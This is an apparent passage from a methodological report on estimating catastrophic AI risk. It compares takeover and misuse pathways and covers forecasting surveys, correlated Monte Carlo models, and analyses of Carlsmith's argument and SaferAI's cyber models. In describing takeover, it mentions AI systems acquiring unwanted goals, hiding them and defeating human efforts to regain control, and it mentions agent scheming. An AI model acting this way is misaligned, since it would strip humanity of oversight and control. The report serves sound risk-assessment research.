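The scale doesn't help if assessors divide one danger into more *scenarios* than another. When several scenarios concern the same group of system characteristics, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest risk level, so that averaging doesn't hide the worst one. In a hypothetical example (not theirs), an assessor describes misuse as ten separate attacks, each with a 1% chance, and takeover as one broad event with an 8% chance. The highest misuse figure is 1%, although the chance of at least one attack could be close to 10%. A matched comparison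 therefore needs outcomes of similar breadth as well as chains of similar length.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues discuss the choice of stages in more detail in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (SaferAI, December 2025), but they have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. Combining their lists of attackers, targets and attack methods would give 560 scenarios, from which they choose a small set. They acknowledge that making scenarios detailed enough to estimate meant giving up some breadth. A figure for one of these scenarios therefore shouldn't be compared directly with a figure for takeover by any AI system.

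Murray and colleagues describe several benefits of dividing a pathway into smaller steps. An expert can judge a small, self-contained step without keeping many factors in mind. A detailed model also shows which steps contribute most to the risk, where a safeguard would help most and where research would most reduce uncertainty. Tests of AI systems usually measure narrow abilities, so modellers can link a narrow step to a particular test.

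Splitting a question into small steps also has substantial drawbacks. An expert who is asked whether a state-backed group will break into a network can draw on knowledge of how such attacks usually turn out, including those that use methods nobody has listed. When the question is split, the modeller has to choose particular methods and leave others out. Experts judging small steps may also picture different attacks, so that their combined figures don't describe one coherent event. The work is slow too, and one model took up to a month of part-time effort from scarce experts.

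Murray and colleagues begin with three quantities: how often attackers start, how likely the sequence is to succeed and how much harm success causes. For misuse they divide the first into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes, because AI could affect the two differently. They then split the probability of success according to five rules:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model includes all the ways in which AI affects it.
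- Avoid steps whose different outcomes would send the attack down different paths.
- Leave out steps that the scenario does not need.
- Leave out steps that would fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers, to avoid counting the same failure twice.
- Stop when choosing particular sub-steps would add more error than letting experts judge the whole, typically because data exist on the result but not on how it comes about.

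These rules are sensible for a single pathway, and the third guards against a common cause of missing routes. But the first and last can make it harder to match the level of detail across pathways. Modellers keep a step whole when records show how often it succeeds, but without records they may keep splitting it to find something an expert can judge. Cyberattacks have a long history and AI takeovers have none, so following the rules could give takeover more stages because less is known about it. Its estimate would then be lower if most of those stages are likely.

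The amount of checking can also differ between pathways. Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This small test suggests that a specialist can notice a badly wrong figure for a familiar step, but nobody has comparable experience of the later stages of an AI takeover.

Some safety analysts set the total first and then divide it. In a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, and allots 1 in 40,000 each to scheming by AI agents and to mistakes. Adding branches can't change the total, because they all share a fixed limit. These are limits the company has to meet, so the equal split is not evidence that the two dangers are equally likely.

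### Comparing dangers with one question each

An analyst can avoid uneven chains by asking a single question about each danger. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining). The superforecasters' medians follow, with ratios calculated for this report.

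| Outcome by 2100 | AI | Engineered pathogens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |

Each figure is the answer to a single question, so different numbers of stages can't explain the gaps. But their size depends heavily on the outcome. AI looks less than three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens for a catastrophe and 38 times as dangerous for extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, while even a terrible pandemic might miss remote islands. Changing the last stage of the template from mass death to extinction could shift a comparison of takeover and misuse just as much.

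The pull formula doesn't describe this group's forecasts on this question, because it never gives less than 15% for a single question and these forecasters gave 0.01%.

The tournament is an imperfect match in other ways too. Participants debated the AI questions for months but answered questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the main event. The categories could also overlap, since terrorists might use AI to help engineer a pathogen. The AI column doesn't isolate takeover, so these figures compare two broad dangers rather than the template's two pathways.

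Asking one question about each danger also does not resolve disagreements about the dangers. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, although most of the few participants whom the institute contacted again in May 2023 kept their answers.

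The format of an answer can affect a risk estimate more than the danger itself does. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less affected, but an analyst comparing two dangers should still ask for both estimates in the same format.

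A later study focused on one kind of misuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of research from 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

| Assumption | Annual risk |
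|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The 1.5% and the 0.38% for extinction from AI don't show that misuse is about four times as dangerous, because the first covers a single year and the second covers the rest of the century. The severity thresholds also differ. The threshold for the epidemic is 100,000 deaths, while the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 million, or 8,000 times as many.

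Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of how much the last stage matters. If the 0.3% applied every year from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 20%. The superforecasters' 0.8% for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens would then imply only about a 4% chance that, if such epidemics happen, one of them kills a tenth of humanity (this report's calculation). The 4% is only an indication, because the studies differ in participants, dates and definitions, but it shows why a forecast of epidemics can't be used as a forecast of catastrophes.

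People can also cause epidemics without AI, so only the risk that AI adds should be compared with the risk of takeover. With the 0.3% as the baseline, the better virology skills add 1.2 percentage points. Murray and colleagues also separate baseline risk from AI's contribution, but they note that loss of control has no comparable baseline. Without AI there would be no AI takeover, so its whole probability counts as AI's contribution.

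The experts' answers also depend on which earlier stages they take for granted. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 0.3% estimate was therefore based on an outdated view of AI, while the 1.5% estimate assumed that capability. A fair comparison would assume the relevant capability for both dangers or for neither. For takeover, the nearest figure from the tournament is the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction from AI if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, up from 0.38% without that assumption.

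The choice of milestone matters too, because "AI has the capability" can mean quite different things for later stages, even within one pathway. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a follow-up to an earlier study, based on a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. They thought the risk would double if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. In the earlier study, forecasters had associated a good score on a written test with a fivefold increase in risk.

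The forecasts in the follow-up also moved closer together after people saw the trial and one another's answers, whereas months of argument about AI in the tournament changed little. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people agree more readily about a stage they can test.

### When one pathway really needs more

Carlsmith's point about "true conjunctiveness" also applies here, because takeover may require more conditions than misuse. An AI system may have to acquire goals nobody wanted, hide them or act on them anyway, and then defeat every attempt to regain control. Misuse may need only one determined person with good enough help. Dividing both pathways into five stages could hide this difference, either by combining several demanding conditions into one takeover stage or by adding stages to misuse that are almost certain.

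Two pathways can be divided into the same stages without having similar probabilities. If a harmful aim is nearly certain for misuse and doubtful for takeover, the analyst can write 99% for one and 40% for the other, and the difference will carry through when the stage probabilities are multiplied. However, people may write a number lower than 99% for a nearly certain stage. If a stage is certain for one pathway, the analyst should fix it at 100% and explain why, which keeps the two lists of stages aligned without requiring an unnecessary guess. Murray and colleagues do something similar in their cyber models, where they don't ask experts how much AI raises a probability that is already above 85%.

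Hidden conditions are harder to handle because someone who judges "a harmful aim is present" in one step may overlook how much it requires, but splitting the stage might make the takeover estimate too low. The analyst can list the stage's conditions, ask people to read them, and still request a single estimate. This keeps the number of estimates equal across pathways, though vivid details can also make an event seem more likely.

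The analyst can also compare the pathways at two matched levels of detail. In an invented example, she estimates the risk of takeover at 12% with three stages and 4% with six, and the risk of misuse at 6% with three and 2% with six. Takeover ranks higher at both levels, but comparing its six-stage estimate with the three-stage estimate for misuse would reverse the order. If the estimate for misuse were instead 6% at both levels, the order would depend on the number of stages. The analyst should then leave the two risks unranked and look for the takeover stages whose estimates fell when she divided them.

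## Running Monte Carlo models with correlated inputs

A Monte Carlo model replaces the single figure for each stage with a range, then multiplies figures drawn from those ranges thousands of times. Unlike a single product, the results show how uncertain the total is. The model can also correct a total that is too low, but only if the stage figures tend to be high or low together and the analyst has not already allowed for that connection.

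### How the simulation works

1. Give each stage a distribution instead of one figure. An analyst who would have said 40% might say that the right figure is probably near 40% and almost certainly between 15% and 70%.
2. Draw one figure at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the drawn figures to get one total.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Read off the mean of the totals and their spread, such as the range that contains the middle 90%.

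The mean is the analyst's probability of the outcome. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10% should put it at 6%.

Stages can be connected in two ways. First, events may affect each other, as when a trillion dollars of damage provokes new laws that make a takeover harder. Conditional probabilities capture this dependence, which would exist even if the analyst knew every probability exactly. Second, the analyst may be unsure about several stage probabilities for the same reason, such as not knowing whether AI will improve gradually or abruptly. If she has underestimated one of these probabilities, she has probably underestimated others too. A simulation represents this shared uncertainty by drawing correlated values for the stage probabilities.

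### What correlation does to the mean

In an example made up for this report, each of two stages has a true probability of either 80% or 40%, and the analyst thinks the two values are equally likely.

| | Both 80% | One of each | Both 40% | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two figures | 64% | 32% | 16% | |
| How often, with independent draws | 25% | 50% | 25% | 36% |
| How often, if they always match | 50% | never | 50% | 40% |

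The independent simulation gives 36%, exactly what the analyst would have got by multiplying 60% by 60%. This always happens. If X and Y are the drawn figures and E stands for the mean, the definition of covariance can be rearranged to give:

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Independent draws have a covariance of zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means. This holds for any number of independent stages, because each added stage is independent of the product of the earlier ones. If the stage means are too low because of the pull toward the middle or weak conditioning, ten thousand independent draws will reproduce that error.

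In the bottom row the covariance is four percentage points, which accounts for the rise from 36% to 40%. The effect grows quickly with the number of stages because every pair contributes. If c is the spread (standard deviation) of each stage as a fraction of its mean, and ρ is the correlation between each pair, then to second order:

mean total ≈ product of the means × (1 + number of pairs × ρ × c²)

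Six stages form 15 pairs, so with a relative spread of 30% and correlations of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 15 × 0.5 × 0.09, or about 1.7. This approximation leaves out the effect of three or more stages being high together, so the exact multiplier depends on the shape of the distributions.

That 1.7 can't be applied directly to Carlsmith's 5%, because a probability can't exceed 100% and a stage with a mean of 95% can therefore have a relative spread of at most 23%. More plausible spreads might be 15 percentage points for his 65% and 40% premises, 10 for the 80% and 4 for the 95%. In this report's own illustration, these spreads with correlations of 0.5 raise the mean from 5.1% to about 7%. Negative correlations would lower it, and some pairs could be negatively correlated if abrupt progress made damage more likely but also led governments to act sooner.

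The mean can also change for a reason unrelated to correlation. If an analyst's best guess for a stage is 95% and her range is 70% to 100%, the mean of her distribution will probably be below 95%. Anyone comparing a simulation with a simple product should therefore check that both use the same stage means.

### Three ways to make draws move together

The most transparent way to correlate inputs is to name their common cause. The model first draws the state of that cause, called a parent node, and then draws the stage figures for that state. A Bayesian network is a diagram of this structure, with arrows from each node to those that depend on it and a conditional probability at every node. In the example below, the parent node is whether AI progress is abrupt or gradual, which are equally likely, and it affects three of Carlsmith's premises. The averages match his figures, but the other numbers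 are made up.

| Premise | Abrupt progress | Gradual progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| All three | 28.8% | 2% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10.4%, compared with 15.4% from the network. With the other three premises unchanged, the total is 7.6% using the network and 5.1% using the simple product. A critic can object to a particular figure in the table, which is much harder to do with a bare correlation of 0.5.

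The same issue arises in models that describe humanity's defences instead of the steps toward disaster. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) compares a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to a Swiss cheese model, in which disaster has to pass through a hole in every layer. He argues that the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than indifference about the layers might first suggest. For example, four independent layers that each fail half the time all fail together 6% of the time. If a shared weakness makes every layer's failure rate either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, all four fail together 21% of the time. These figures are this report's, not Grossi's.

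Larger networks can model both events that must all happen and alternative paths to an outcome. The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) set out to do this, multiplying probabilities in the first case and adding them in the second. But each extra arrow requires more conditional probabilities, and an analyst who has no evidence for them is only adding guesses that the bigger diagram makes harder to see.

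A copula, a function that joins separate distributions, can correlate the stages without specifying what causes the correlation. In the common Gaussian version, the computer draws six correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding stage's distribution. Every stage keeps its original mean and range, so any change in the mean total comes from the correlation. However, six stages need 15 correlations, which must be consistent with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.62. Even a consistent set doesn't determine how often all six stages are extreme at once, because different copulas can have the same correlations.

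The last way is to draw one expert at a time and use that expert's figures for every stage. If an expert is pessimistic about one stage and also about the next, the simulation preserves that pattern. The six-premise estimates by Carlsmith, Soares and Kokotajlo show how much this can matter. Their products are 5%, 69% and 44%, so drawing by person gives a mean of 39%. Choosing a person separately for each premise gives 29% (the author's arithmetic). These three people are not a representative sample, and neither figure is a forecast.

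Drawing by expert captures disagreement between experts, but not the uncertainty within one expert's view that affects several stages at once. If ten experts all give the same ranges, the method adds no correlation, even if each of them worries that abrupt progress would make every stage more likely. It also adds none when a single analyst supplies all the estimates.

### Counting the same dependence twice

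The network above raised the estimate from 5.1% to 7.6%, but the increase may be an error. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so they may already reflect what he would infer about the kind of world he was in if the earlier premises were true.

In the network, if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, the chance of abrupt progress rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a trillion dollars of damage becomes 72.5%, compared with Carlsmith's conditional figure of 65%. If that damage then happens, the chance of disempowerment becomes 53%, compared with his 40%. If he revised his conditional figures correctly, the network does not match his view, and his total should stay at 5.1%. If he forgot to revise them, 7.6% is closer to the total he should have given, assuming the invented figures.

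For two stages, the general rule is:

P(B|A) = E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) / E[X]

X is the uncertain probability of A, and Y is the uncertain probability of B once A has happened. A correct P(B|A) already includes the covariance between X and Y, so an analyst who uses it as the mean of Y and then correlates the draws counts the covariance twice. In the example with stages of 80% or 40%, the correct conditional probability for the second stage is 67%. If the analyst centres the second stage's distribution there, with values of 87% and 47%, and pairs high values with high and low with low, the simulation gives a 44% probability of both stages happening instead of 40%.

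The error can be much bigger in a long chain. If six correctly conditional figures multiply to 13%, a multiplier of 1.7 would wrongly raise the result to 22%.

An analyst can avoid this by asking for each stage's probability in each state of the world and using the parent node to combine the answers. If she has only conditional figures and trusts them, she can use correlated draws to find the spread, but she should lower the stage means until the mean of the simulated totals matches the product of the original figures. If she doubts that people revised their estimates enough, she should ask them again rather than choose a correlation that raises the total to a level she finds more comfortable.

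### How *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reached 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the best-known simulation of Carlsmith's argument, lowered the risk estimate. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose central estimate of the probability of catastrophe, given the invention of AGI, was 15%. The essayist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that AGI would be invented and added a stage to exclude deliberate misuse.

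| Stage, if AGI is invented | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% |
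| Average of people's direct estimates | 23.2% |

The simulation used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to study why nobody has seen signs of aliens. It picked one person's answer at random for each of the six stages, independently of the other stages, and multiplied the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3% and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%.

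That difference comes from the choice of average, not from taking uncertainty seriously. The averages in the table are geometric means of the odds, and so is the 1.6%. In reply to a commenter, the essayist multiplied the arithmetic means for each stage instead and got 9.7%. Because the draws were independent, the simulation's arithmetic mean should also be 9.7%, apart from small differences due to missing answers. Several commenters argued that 9.7% should have been the headline figure.

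Taking the geometric mean of people's answers for each stage can give a different result from taking it of their totals. If one person says 99% for a stage and another says 1%, the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 50%, because the two answers are equally far from even odds. But when each person multiplies their stages together, the 99% leaves the total almost unchanged while the 1% divides it by a hundred, and the geometric mean of those two effects is a reduction to about a tenth. A few very low answers can therefore pull the headline estimate far below the product of the stage averages.

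Defenders of the geometric mean replied that it has a good record for pooling forecasts, and that one very high estimate can dominate an ordinary average. That argument is reasonable for combining real people's forecasts, but most of the 5,000 totals combine answers from several people and may not match anyone's view. One commenter suggested pooling each person's own total instead.

The analogy with aliens also fails here. The essay quotes an example in which a coin toss decides whether there are 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none, so the mean is a poor guide to whether we are alone. If a coin toss instead decides whether an AI catastrophe is certain or impossible, the mean risk of 50% is the probability of catastrophe. The essayist replied that any single figure is misleading and that funders should plan separately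 for low-risk and high-risk worlds.

That advice holds only if the simulated totals describe different possible worlds, and they may not. A commenter imagined one person who is sure that survival depends on a fair coin toss, and another who thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard but doesn't know which. Both answer 50%, so the simulation treats them identically, although only the second believes that there are low-risk and high-risk worlds. The finding that half of the totals are below 3% therefore describes combinations of survey answers, and is not good evidence that we have an even chance of living in a world with a risk below 3%.

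The essay calls its method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, the first AGI might be a simulated human brain, which could make AGI easier both to invent and to align. The essayist tried to model such correlations and concluded that the problem wasn't fatal, but that a better statistician would have to solve it.

Low answers clustered in the survey. According to the essayist, ten of the 42 people gave at least one figure below 10%, and three of those gave three or more such figures. If the 19 low answers had been scattered at random, the expected number of people with three or more would be about 0.3 (this report's rough calculation, which treats all stages alike). The essayist accepted some correlation but thought it too weak to change the conclusion.

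The choice of average makes the effect of correlation hard to test. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and the mean of a sum doesn't depend on correlation, so the geometric mean of the totals stays the same however strongly the stages are correlated. The geometric mean of odds is somewhat sensitive to correlation, but only slightly when most totals are small. The essay reports that merging some stages left its geometric mean largely unaffected, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The arithmetic nearly guarantees that result, so it is weak evidence that the estimate is robust to correlation.

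### Carlsmith's range

In the 2022 version of his report, Carlsmith gives the range from his low-end and high-end figures as about 1% to about 40%, instead of the 0.1% to 40% mentioned earlier. He also tried Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that samples from ranges. He notes that sampling narrows the range a bit but misses certain sorts of correlation.

Setting every premise to its low end, and then every premise to its high end, assumes that the premises are perfectly correlated. When the draws are independent, a high value for one premise is usually combined with a low value for another, so extreme results are rare.

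Suppose the six ranges are equally wide in proportional terms. Independent sampling would then shrink a range of 1–40% to about 3–13%, while correlations of 0.5 would give about 1.5–26% (author's illustration). An analyst who samples independently may therefore report far too much confidence, even if the mean is right. That would be a serious mistake when deciding on a precaution that makes sense only if the risk could plausibly reach 20%.

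Relatively small changes to the probability of each premise are also enough to span Carlsmith's range. An average of 46% per premise gives a final estimate of about 1%, and an average of 86% gives 40%. Few people would be sure enough of six such judgments to rule out either end of the range.

### SaferAI's cyberattack models

The most detailed application so far is to cybercrime. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between them. They fit a probability distribution to those answers. For each draw, they pick one expert at random and sample a value for every part of the model from that expert's distributions.

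Their method represents shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, with parent nodes. They describe copulas as an option when nobody can identify the shared cause, but leave them out for simplicity. They also set leak terms to zero. They acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although more people may try an attack that works more often. In this report's own example, there are either 100 or 300 attackers, each making one attempt, and the success rate is either 5% or 15%, with both values of each input equally likely. If the two inputs are independent, the expected number of successes is 20. If the high values always occur together, it is 25.

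*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Several steps depend on a parent node that represents an AI system's score on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The main results fix this score at a chosen level. The parent node still explains why several steps become easier together as AI improves, but because the score is fixed, it can't make the draws vary together within a run.

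They ask for each step's chance of success given only the previous step and the benchmark score. This works if completing a step means the attacker has completed all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones add no further information. Otherwise it is a form of weak conditioning. For example, suppose the success probabilities of six steps are equally likely to be all 80% or all 40%. The correct chance of completing all six is 13.3%, but conditioning each step only on the previous one gives 7.9% (the author's arithmetic).

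Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, a language model answered as five invented experts. The risk models suggest the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

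Human experts and the language model both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the experts expected far larger increases in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. Their probabilities were close, with an average gap within 6%, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human distribution was also so skewed by a few very bad possibilities that its mean lay above the middle half of the draws.

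The two scenarios in which AI appeared to *reduce* harm, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, show how a simulated mean can mislead. The language model's explanations included the possibility that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the model also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, and Murray and colleagues think this lowered the means further. The curve they use for quantities has a mean of (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6. In this report's own example, a best guess of $1 million in damage with a range of $0.1–10 million gives a mean of $2.35 million. Narrowing the range to $0.5–1.5 million while keeping the same best guess reduces the mean to $1 million.

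### Where a correlation figure could come from

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate correlations between stages, but analysts can check whether experts who give high probabilities for one stage also give high probabilities for others. A critic of stage-based estimates converted the probabilities from Carlsmith's reviewers to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of stages. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each had an independent 50% chance of being positive, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

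The critic warned readers to give this almost no weight. The 15 correlations aren't independent, since each premise appears in five of them. The critic also admitted that the result might not have appeared in the post if it had pointed the other way. The analysis left out one reviewer and divided Soares's merged figures equally among several premises. This makes his high figures move together automatically, which can create positive correlations in a small group.

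Even a large and careful survey would show only that people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about others. This is the right information for drawing by expert, but it doesn't measure how strongly one person's uncertainties about the stages are linked. One person might give more pessimistic estimates than another at every stage because of temperament, even though both think the stages are unrelated.

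Repeated trials can provide better data for narrower questions. Lin and colleagues' 2026 measurements of household tasks show that an AI agent's success at one step is often correlated with its success at the others. But these are correlations between events, and a model of uncertain stage probabilities requires the correlation between the probabilities themselves. Substituting one for the other could badly misstate the total.

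Forecasting records could help more. Researchers can use resolved questions to measure whether, and how strongly, underestimating one kind of AI progress correlates with underestimating others. The result might not carry over to a catastrophe by 2070, but it would at least be evidence about errors in judgment.

An analyst can also estimate the correlation by asking a person directly. Suppose that person has put both the alignment premise and the disempowerment premise at 40%, with equal spreads. She can ask herself what probability she would give disempowerment if further research persuaded her that the alignment figure should have been 60%. If her answer moves from 40% to 50%, half as far as the alignment figure did, the implied correlation is about 0.5. The question has to be about research that changes the probability, because learning that the premise is *true* would bring back the double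 counting.

Whatever the source, the analyst should run the model with several correlations and report how much the answer changes. With the spreads suggested earlier for Carlsmith's premises, the mean is 5.1% with no correlation, about 6% at 0.25, 7% at 0.5 and 9% if all six always move together (the author's approximation). These increases apply only if his figures don't already account for the dependence. Correlating these distributions can't raise the mean to 30%, so someone who thinks that is the right answer has to argue that some stage figures are too low or that important routes are missing.
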